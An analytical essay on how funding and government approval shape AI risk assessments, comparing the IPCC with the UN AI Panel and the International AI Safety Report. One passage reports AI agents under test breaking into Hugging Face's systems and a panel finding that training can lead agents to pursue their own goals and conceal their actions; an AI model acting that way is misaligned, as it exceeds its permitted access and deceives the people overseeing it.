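# How funding dependence shapes intergovernmental scientific assessments of AI risk

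## How states pay for, staff and approve a scientific assessment

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which experts evaluate the existing research on a question. They judge how strong the research is and where researchers disagree, without running new experiments, and write long chapters with a short summary in front. Governments pay for most international assessments, and in some bodies they also nominate the authors and agree on the wording of the summary. Some assessment bodies could not do their work if one or a few funders stopped paying, which is called funding dependence. This raises the question of whether their findings can stay neutral.

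Two international efforts now assess AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI Panel), a group of 40 experts, to report every year on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Independent experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the British government funds its secretariat, or permanent staff.

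Both are young, so most of the evidence comes from older bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature. The ozone panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, until the bank ended it in 2021. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

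Governments do not approve the text of every assessment they fund. They approve the summaries of IPCC and IPBES reports sentence by sentence. They also fund the ozone panels, the cancer agency and the International AI Safety Report, but do not negotiate the wording of those reports. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the UN AI Panel, has no clause on government approval of the panel's reports.

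### From mandate to renewal

Governments write the mandate that begins an assessment. The General Assembly, for instance, limited the UN AI Panel to non-military AI. A funder with influence over the mandate can keep a whole subject out of the assessment, and readers of later drafts will not see that it was excluded.

The next step is to choose the questions. Under the IPCC's procedures for its reports (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. The plenary, where all member governments meet, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter that draws on interviews and observation of IPCC sessions, describes larger emitters at this stage resisting chapter headings that would have opened the division between "developed" and "developing" countries to analysis. A funder can also influence the choice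 less visibly, by offering money for one topic and none for another.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a committee of scientists elected by governments, selects the authors and may add experts whom nobody nominated. IPCC authors are volunteers, so a government that gives its scientists time and travel money will tend to have more of them selected. The authors write the drafts with help from a technical support unit, a small staff that one government usually pays. That government could staff the unit well or badly, or close it.

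Outside review at the IPCC has three stages. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Any member may comment, but some lack the staff. *The Politics of Approval* cites an IPCC survey in which 31.6% of respondents from developing countries and economies in transition had carried out no government review of any product from two assessment rounds, compared with 12.5% of those from developed countries. It suggests that the true gap may be wider, because so few of the poorer countries answered.

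Governments then meet to endorse the result, which the IPCC does at two main levels. In line-by-line approval, delegates must agree to each sentence of the summary before publication. In acceptance, governments endorse the long chapters as a whole without negotiating their wording, and the lead authors stay responsible for the content. IPBES works the same way. In February 2026 its plenary approved the summary of an assessment of business and biodiversity and accepted the chapters, according to a paper of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Approval can also affect the chapters, since IPCC authors may have to change a chapter after acceptance to make it consistent with the newly approved summary.

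Governments often pay directly for the translation and printing needed to publish an assessment. The last stage is renewal. During a review at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the UN AI Panel continues, so the panel's first members are writing for the governments that will decide its future. IPCC members are also supposed to review the IPCC's rules at least every five years, but in March 2026 they put the review off to future sessions "as appropriate", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

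### The kinds of money

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes under an agreed scale. It is the hardest kind of funding to withdraw. A state can stop owing it only by leaving the organisation. It can pay late, but under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the Assembly excuses it.

Voluntary contributions are payments that a state or private donor chooses to make and may stop. The IPCC runs on them, at about $9 million a year according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Governments pay into a trust fund for the panel's work and face no penalty if they don't pay. The United States had supplied nearly a third of the panel's income since the panel's founding when President Trump halted US payments in 2017, according to Climate Home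 News' *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap*.

The IPCC's members have considered a firmer arrangement. The financial procedures that the IPCC (2011) revised at Kampala include a draft paragraph on a non-binding "indicative scale" of contributions, modelled on the UN's own scale, under which no country would pay more than 25% of the total or less than 0.01%. Governments deferred the decision, and the paragraph remains in the text but is treated as if it were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that has not been agreed.

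Earmarked money can be spent only on a purpose the donor names. It can be as easy to stop as any other gift, and it also influences what gets written, since a body with plenty of money for a chapter on one subject and none for another will probably write the first. In-kind contributions are support in the form of staff, premises, data or travel. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, houses the IPCC's secretariat and pays for the secretary's post, while member governments support the technical units, meetings and translation. In-kind support is the least conspicuous kind on paper, but it may be the most awkward to lose. Another donor can replace missing money in a week, but if a support unit closes halfway through a draft, the assessment loses the people who know where everything is.

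### Paying is not the same as blocking

A funder can withdraw or set conditions. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member government objects, so any member can block a text or a budget even if it pays nothing. People who complain that "governments control the report" often confuse these two powers.

In an invented example, a body has 100 member states and a budget of 10 million francs. Arland pays 4 million of it and Borland pays nothing. Both governments dislike a sentence in the draft summary: "Tests before release often miss dangerous capabilities."

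Suppose Arland uses only its money. It can threaten to withhold its 4 million next year, which will worry the secretariat, but the sentence stands unless somebody gives way. If other members make up the sum, Arland has no leverage. Borland has no contribution to withhold, but it can object in the approval session, and the sentence cannot pass until Borland is satisfied. Borland can also object to next year's budget, and then nobody may spend Arland's 4 million.

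Now change the rules. If the experts publish on their own authority, Borland loses its hold over the sentence and Arland keeps its own. If instead 40 countries share the cost equally, Arland's threat shrinks to almost nothing, but Borland can still block. A cure for one power leaves the other alone. (Arland, as a member, can of course block as well, which is why a large payer's success in changing a text does not by itself reveal which power it used.)

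IPCC members must adopt each year's budget by consensus before the secretary has authority to spend it, so any government can block it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed to agree on a budget and, for the sixth meeting in a row, on when to publish the next three reports. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal supporters of publishing two of the three after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. The other governments needed their agreement regardless of how much they had paid into the trust fund. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed session agreed on the 2027 budget on 4 December, less than a month before the year began, and deferred the timeline to March.

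Members have more power to block a text in practice than the written rules give them. The IPCC (2013) principles require members to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, the dissenters explain their views and may have them recorded, so the panel could in theory publish over an objection. The financial procedures contain no such fallback for the budget.

### How to test for neutrality

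A finding is neutral if it would have read the same whoever had paid for it or reviewed it. This cannot be tested directly, because nobody can rerun an assessment with a different funder. Researchers can instead check whether a finding was watered down, meaning that it was weakened, made vaguer or removed at a government's request while the evidence in the chapters stayed the same. They can then check whether this happens more often in favour of those who pay.

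Comparing drafts with the approved text is the most direct method. The IPCC makes this possible by publishing the review drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. On the last draft of a 2014 summary about cutting emissions, one reviewer called a statement about developed countries' historical responsibility "biased and factually incorrect". Another wanted to delete a phrase about fast-growing emissions in countries without targets under the Kyoto Protocol. But *The Politics of Approval* notes that the published collection mostly omits the country's name, so readers usually can't tell who applied the pressure. A changed sentence may also just be an improvement, which readers can only determine by checking it against the chapter. Comparing drafts also misses anything the authors never wrote down.

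Budget records show who paid, how much and when. The secretariat's programme and budget paper for the IPCC (2025) lists every member's cash contributions since the trust fund began, with a monthly breakdown for the current year, so a researcher can compare the timing of a funding cut with that of a change in a text. A match in timing justifies further investigation but does not show that the cut caused the change. A funder whose wishes everyone already respects never needs to cut its contributions, so its influence would not appear as a cut in these records.

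*The Politics of Approval* calculates that fourteen countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted IPCC summaries in the last two rounds, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. Funding could explain these shares, but the fourteen also have many climate scientists, and nearly all of these countries had a seat on the bureau or a co-chair. Author lists cannot separate these causes, and they do not show what any author did in the role.

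The remaining kind of evidence is a documented instruction, such as a letter, an email or the minutes of a meeting in which an official asks for a different result. This comes closest to proving that someone tried to change the result, but the drafts are still needed to tell whether the attempt worked. The absence of such a document proves little, because people can pressure a scientist by phone.

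### Self-censorship and authority

The argument against funding dependence is that it can distort an assessment even if nobody asks for changes. Authors and staff know which findings will upset a large funder or stall an approval session, so they choose safer words in advance or leave the point out. If this is right, findings are already softened or missing in the first draft, and comparing drafts with the final text will understate the distortion.

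Some of the conditions for self-censorship are certainly present. *The Politics of Approval* describes organisers choosing the drafting team for a summary with likely objections in mind, and government comments that show beforehand which words will cause trouble. But anticipating objections may only make a sentence clearer and easier to defend. Most IPCC authors are also paid by universities and institutes, so a cut in the trust fund would hurt the secretariat's staff well before it hurt them. The argument is also hard to disprove, because someone determined to believe it can count an unchanged draft as proof that the authors had censored themselves thoroughly. Testing it requires a comparison from outside the process, such as what the same scientists write in their own papers, or the findings of a body whose texts governments do not approve.

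The case for government approval is that it gives an assessment authority. In a statement on its procedures, the IPCC (2010) listed "word-by-word, consensus approval, by governments" among the four sources of its reports' integrity, alongside balanced author teams, full coverage of the literature and two stages of review. Part of the reasoning is that with so many people checking the text, one or a few individuals have little room to shape the message. The political reason is that a government that has agreed to a sentence finds it hard to disown it in later negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that too much government involvement makes a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them.

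The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A summary can be weaker than its chapters and still have more influence than the chapters alone. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the wording was weakened in each case. The arguments are also partly about different powers, approving the text and funding the work. If approval confers authority, it does so because many governments agree to the text, which is no reason to let one or two of them pay for most of the work.

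## The UN scientific panel on AI and its donors

UN rules give governments no right to approve the text of reports by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the panel's *FAQ* describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". But the panel works with borrowed UN staff and gifts from a few donors, and its secretariat has written that it could not have done its job without them.

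Both arrangements go back to the UN General Assembly's founding resolution, number 79/325. Five of its twelve clauses bear on independence.

### What the resolution requires

Clause 2 requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, both when they are nominated and throughout their service. It does not assign anyone to assess the disclosures, and it does not require that they be published or acted on. A member could disclose a salary from an AI developer and then draft the passage about that developer's products without violating the clause.

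Under clause 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration", but no government is entitled to a seat. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve. The employer limit stops one company from filling the panel, but twenty companies from the same industry could still fill it with two members each.

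In clause 10, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so it provides no new money for the work. In clause 11, it encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The clause does not limit the size of a contribution or forbid earmarking, and AI developers may give on the same terms as governments. It does not specify whether "public" covers the amount or only the donor's name.

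Clause 12 allows the Assembly to decide during its 2027 review whether the panel continues. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly could close the panel while they are still serving. It is unclear what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

The panel's funding dependence comes mainly from clauses 10 and 11, which together leave it with whatever staff time the agencies can spare and whatever donors choose to give.

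### How the clauses changed in 2025

Negotiations on the resolution began in January 2025, led by Spain and Costa Rica. Three surviving drafts can be compared with the final text: the second revision put before the UN General Assembly, the third revision of 24 June and the fourth revision of July.

| | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
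| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees as members | No bar | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Voluntary contributions | No duty to publish | Public | Public | Public |
| 2027 review | A review of the panel | Assembly may decide on continuation | Same | Same |

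The rules on funding and conflicts of interest became stricter in June and stayed that way. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary of that draft, also notes its stronger disclosure language and greater emphasis on transparent funding. One change may have weakened the rules. The second revision referred to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest, while every later version says only "all conflicts of interest". The drafters may have thought that "all" covered everything, but a member can honestly believe that a perceived conflict is not a conflict, and the shorter wording makes it easier to leave out.

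The wording on nominations gave weight to governments' candidates in June. This provision was removed in July and restored in August. The sequence fits the account of Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries. He says his bloc wanted more say in nominations and a light channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final text gave the developing countries consideration for their nominees but did not create a standing body of governments above the panel.

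The two sides agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, though they adopted weaker protection than some outsiders had proposed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. According to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*, a coalition of civil society groups wanted to exclude people with industry backing from membership and prevent donors from shaping the agenda. The Assembly required members to disclose such ties and donors' gifts to be made public, but it prohibited neither.

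The resolution also left out the panel's working rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on comparable principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution out of expediency. The panel's chairs therefore have to devise the rules as well as apply them. This protects the scientists from governments that might write the rules in their own favour, but until the panel publishes its rules, outsiders cannot check whether it has followed them.

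The resolution passed by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up their priorities, notably training and expertise for poorer countries. Denmark, for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Both statements appear in the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not force a vote on the panel that day, although it forced one on another resolution.

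### Forty members and a contested vote

The open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The same three UN bodies now supply staff to the panel's secretariat.

By February 2026 the United States had changed its approach and asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also objected to the "nontransparent way"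 the UN had chosen the members, as the Inquirer quoted her, and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Under a consensus rule, either of the two opponents could have stopped the appointments, but the Assembly outvoted them and the panel began work three weeks later. The United States, like every other government, cannot block a sentence in the panel's reports. It is also not among the donors the panel has named, so it has no donation to withdraw. It could still affect the panel by withholding its ordinary UN dues, which pay for much of the organisation that lends the panel its staff, or by campaigning to close the panel in 2027.

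Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. Its representative said that the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which might create a conflict of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI", and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. His role at Sberbank is narrower than managing the bank, but the concern remains because his employer is largely owned by the Russian state and develops its own language models, giving it the interests of both a government and an AI developer.

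Several others work for companies with a stake in AI. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. These are presumably the four who Oweke says hold primary positions at big US technology firms. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but has directed a Chinese research laboratory since 2023. The page lists nobody who works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

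The six or seven members who depend on a company for their salary cannot outvote the rest of the panel, but they probably have more to lose by offending their employer than the panel has by offending a donor. They also chose their own working groups, so a company scientist could help draft the section closest to the employer's business. However, a panel without industry scientists would know less about the systems it assesses.

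In response to such concerns, the British representative urged the members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish the procedures. His request implied that readers should be able to check the panel's independence. The panel has met the request only in part, describing some of its methods at public meetings but not setting out a full procedure in its first report.

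### Who paid for the first report

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 40 names, a South African journalist asked how the UN could support a new panel when it expected to run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding for this purpose" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). When then asked whether the United States would pay its dues, he answered only that obligations were obligations.

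The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. On the last pages, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, for "financial and in-kind contributions". It adds that without these contributions the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

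Taken literally, the sentence thanking donors is an admission of funding dependence. Thank-you notes tend to exaggerate, but the panel's short history makes this one believable. The members first met in March and had to deliver a report by July. They held more than 60 meetings online and one in person, in Madrid in April. Spain had offered in February to host that meeting, so hosting it may have been part of Spain's contribution. The donor list does not separate cash from other help.

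In June, the panel's two chairs briefed the General Assembly. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the British-funded International AI Safety Report, called the Madrid meeting vital to the work. "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please," he told the delegates. Later that morning, some delegates said what they wanted the panel to write about. India asked it to give AI's opportunities equal attention and not to make risks its "sole focus". The European Union, to which two of the three donor governments belong, suggested nine subjects for short thematic reports. Russia wanted the panel to concentrate on what it called the global majority.

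The resolution provides for these sessions so that the panel can hear governments' views, so there was nothing improper in this. But the panel was asking for money and receiving requests about its content at the same meeting. Maria Ressa, the panel's other chair and a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said members were already discussing reports on the environment and child safety. Both overlap with subjects on the European list, but they are also obvious subjects for an AI panel, so the overlap is weak evidence that the Europeans influenced the choice.

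Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technology, coordinates the panel's secretariat, and his office provides the two people listed under fundraising and logistics. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to that office. UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to expand their own mandates, he writes, so governments wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies. Other agencies do contribute staff, but Gill's office still coordinates the work and raises the money.

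The panel has somewhat limited these staff's influence on the text. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and wording, while the university remains their employer for administrative purposes. The report also lists nine other UN staff as rapporteurs, from agencies including UNESCO and the UN human rights office, but the note explaining this arrangement does not mention them.

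### Who controls the text

The preliminary report states that the panel had full discretion over its content and that the report does not represent the views of the UN. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel's other safeguards included continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents.

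She was answering a question from the European Union about members with ties to technology companies, laboratories and national institutes. When a concern about undue influence comes up, she said, "we're very transparent about it among the panel". This may help members trust one another, but people outside the panel can't tell which concerns arose or how the members settled them.

Bengio said that at the end of the drafting, each member could examine the whole report and choose whether to sign off on it. A member who refused could have the disagreement recorded at the end, but could not veto what the majority had agreed. Nobody refused. A member whose employer or government disliked a finding could therefore dissent but not hold up the report, whereas a single government can do so in a body that requires consensus.

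Members could still weaken the text through ordinary negotiation. Ressa told the Assembly that reaching agreement among 40 scientists had pushed the report toward the centre, and that readers should treat it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She implied that some members would have written a more alarming report. The compromise she describes was among scientists, and it would have happened with any donor or none.

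### Criticism of the first report

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had asked the public to trust it without giving them a way to check. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), they treat independence from states and independence from industry separately, and find that the report demonstrates neither.

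Their clearest evidence is that the report names the four donors but gives no amounts, no conditions and no division between cash and other support. Naming donors, they write, "is not the same as managing their influence". The omission matters because the size of a donor's share determines its leverage. The published list doesn't show whether Germany, Japan, Spain and the foundation each gave a quarter, in which case the others might cover the gap if one left, or whether one gave 80%, in which case the panel would have to worry about that donor in particular.

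The report also omits individual members' declarations of interest. Clause 2 requires members to make these declarations, but the public cannot see them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. The absence of public declarations therefore does not by itself make the AI panel less strict than the IPCC. A more important difference may be that the panel has not described an equivalent committee.

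Tucker and colleagues also object that the report smooths over disagreement, even though the panel has said that its task includes documenting disagreements between scientists. They quote it as stating that "no member endorses every point". The actual wording, that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", is milder. But it partly supports their complaint, because readers learn from it that members may disagree with something in the report, but not who disagrees or about what. Bengio's account of the sign-off only partly answers this. Members could record a formal dissent, but one who disliked a few paragraphs and accepted the rest would probably have signed.

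Another objection concerns the panel's evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel then relied heavily on material from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrected for possible bias in those sources. For example, according to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the report's box on dangerous hacking abilities bases its claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model, on two pages by Anthropic and one by a participant in Anthropic's security project.

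The panel could reply that its mandate is to assess existing research, and that developers often have the only access to their newest models. That explains why it used developers' sources, but not why it failed to warn readers about them where it cited them. A developer that publishes the only data on a question can shape an assessment of it without giving the assessors any money.

The critics are less persuasive about government control. They say it is unclear whether states filter the panel's reports as they do IPCC summaries, but the panel's FAQ had ruled this out before the report appeared. They are careful elsewhere, writing that the missing information is "not evidence of capture" and disclosing that Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, sat on the UN advisory body that had proposed the panel. The Omidyar Network has supported both the panel and Tech Policy Press, which still published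 the criticism and disclosed the grants it had received.

### The Omidyar Network and Anthropic

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

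At least one of the panel's four named donors belongs to the same philanthropic group as an investor in an AI developer. The investor, the Omidyar Network, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The Guardian did not say how large the investment was.

The philanthropy also has a view on whether bodies like the panel should exist. Anamitra Deb, its managing director for responsible technology, co-wrote *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, which urged donors to help build such a body. This suggests a motive for the gift unrelated to the shares. A donor that wants international oversight of AI may fund a scientific panel because it wants the panel to succeed. But it might also prefer a report that makes the case for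 oversight look strong, and that preference can bias the report just as the donor's investments can.

A conflict of interest arises from a person's or donor's position, whether or not anyone acts on it. The UN's acknowledgement is therefore a good reason to publish the size and terms of the gift. Ahmed or anyone else would need evidence about a particular finding to show that the gift changed the panel's work.

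### Looking for an effect on the findings

Such evidence is hard to get. Outsiders cannot easily compare drafts, since Tucker and colleagues were still asking the panel in July to publish records of its deliberations and responses to comments. Nobody can compare payments with changes in the text without knowing the amounts and dates of the gifts. No instruction from a donor to the panel has become public. That leaves outsiders to check whether the findings suit the donors.

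The panel's first thematic brief, of 21 September, has some relevance to Anthropic's investors. It examines an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, states that stopping this incident does not mean people can reliably control AI agents. It adds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

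The brief is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a donor with shares in an AI developer bought gentle treatment for developers. An Anthropic shareholder might welcome a report about a failure at OpenAI, but the brief's criticism of training methods covers the whole industry, including Anthropic. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter for collective security as well as for companies. Investors trying to protect the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for either.

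Alarming findings are weaker evidence against a less obvious kind of influence, because they can also help a developer, for example by making its models seem more powerful or by encouraging regulation that smaller competitors could not afford. The section on Mythos is troubling because a company's claims about its model's dangerous abilities also advertise the model. If both reassuring and alarming findings could suit an investor, readers cannot tell from a report's tone whether the investor influenced it.

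The three donor governments, Germany, Spain and Japan, had less at stake in the report's harshest passages than the United States and China did. The panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%, and that companies in those two countries developed almost all the leading general-purpose models. It warned that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. Because these findings did not embarrass the donors, they are not evidence that the panel would resist donor pressure.

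The report's treatment of regulation is a better test of donor influence. Germany and Spain apply the EU's AI Act, and the panel wrote that existing governance instruments were fragmented and that their effectiveness in practice was rarely measured. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report obscured the value of regulation already in force, citing the Act as one example. If the two governments had been steering the text, they would probably have asked for more favorable treatment of their own law. The panel also wrote that many advanced economies lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models, which is unflattering to its donors.

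Donating does not seem to have gained countries places on the panel. Four of its 40 members come from donor countries, two from Germany and one each from Japan and Spain. The United States and China also have two members each, and neither is on the list of donors.

Objections to the report's emphasis point more to the influence of its members than of its funders. Tucker and colleagues noticed that it gives most prominence to the newest AI models and to catastrophic risk, which are also research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that Bengio's concern with extreme risks has shaped the report's definition of AI and draws attention away from the people who build it. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wanted the panel to make the ownership and business model of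 large technology companies its central finding, and argued that the panel's own data supported this.

A report could include too little about who owns AI because companies influenced it, because a group of computer scientists wrote mainly about computer science, or because 40 people settled for wording that most of them could accept. The panel could help readers distinguish between these explanations by publishing how it chose and ranked its topics, since donor amounts alone would not be enough.

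The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Assembly session that may decide the panel's future opens four months later. Until then, the panel will need donors to keep paying for its meetings.

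## The International AI Safety Report, funded by one government

Unlike the UN panel, which has several donors, the International AI Safety Report has one main backer. The British government commissioned it, chose its chair and supplies most of the staff who run it. But under the report's published rules, no government, including Britain's, can block a sentence from being included.

### The commission from Bletchley Park

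Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It limited the meeting to the safety of broad AI models at the research frontier, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. On the second day, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on the science of frontier AI. The UK government's statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the project a "narrowly defined scope" and excluded policy recommendations. It also announced that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio as chair and would set up the secretariat. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said that the other countries had welcomed "the UK's initiative".

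Britain's support consists largely of staff. The secretariat is based in the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Nine of its employees worked on the 2026 edition, alongside five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The contributor pages list these people but do not show the project's cost or whether the writers are paid. Without Britain, the report would lose almost two-thirds of its secretariat. Mila might keep a smaller version going, but the arrangement is still close to funding dependence.

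The AI Safety Institute has at times treated the report as its own. In May 2024, it listed the interim edition as "Product 3" alongside its software for testing models.

### Who reviews the drafts and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published three months before the first edition, sets out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior researchers to advise them, and has the final say on scope and wording. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises the chair on whom to choose.

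Governments choose only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and each government nominates one. On the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, roughly half the national nominees worked for ministries or state agencies. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes, though Japan nominated an executive at Sony.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) outlines the review process. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combine the drafts, and the whole text goes to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Under the 2024 rules, the nominees also meet at least twice, chaired by Bengio, and the secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. The nominees later see a near-final version. If they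 cannot agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used that right to dissent in the interim edition of May 2024. He objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might weaken the report's influence on policymakers, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes both objections at the back. The tables of contents of the two later editions list no section for dissent, although footnotes could still contain some.

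In the same edition, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that Britain agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The later editions state that the writers had "full discretion" over the content. The UK government goes further on its *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, claiming "no industry or government influence over the content". That is too strong, because officials on the advisory panel comment on drafts, and British civil servants coordinate the edits and are supposed to advise Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. It would be more accurate to say that no government could impose or veto a sentence.

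The secretariat has a larger role than governments wanted for UN staff on the UN panel, whom they wanted to handle only administration and logistics, as Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. An adviser who meets the chair regularly can influence a text without any formal power over it.

Companies also review the report. Bengio excluded them from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but the reviewers of the full edition of January 2025 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. All five reviewed the 2026 edition too, and OpenAI joined them.

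The 2024 rules covered only the first report and called for a review before any further report. By July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which links to the rules, showed one update, to the list of panel members. The review of the 2026 edition followed the same broad pattern, but it is unclear whether anyone formally renewed the rules for it.

### Editions and the American withdrawal

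The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department.

Two short updates followed that autumn because, as Bengio explained, the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological, cyber and other risks. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and how developers manage risk. Both still described a panel of 30 countries.

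The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 without the United States, though China stayed on the list of countries. The change is easy to miss because the new edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", while the old one referred to 30 countries alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of countries as 29 in its abstract.

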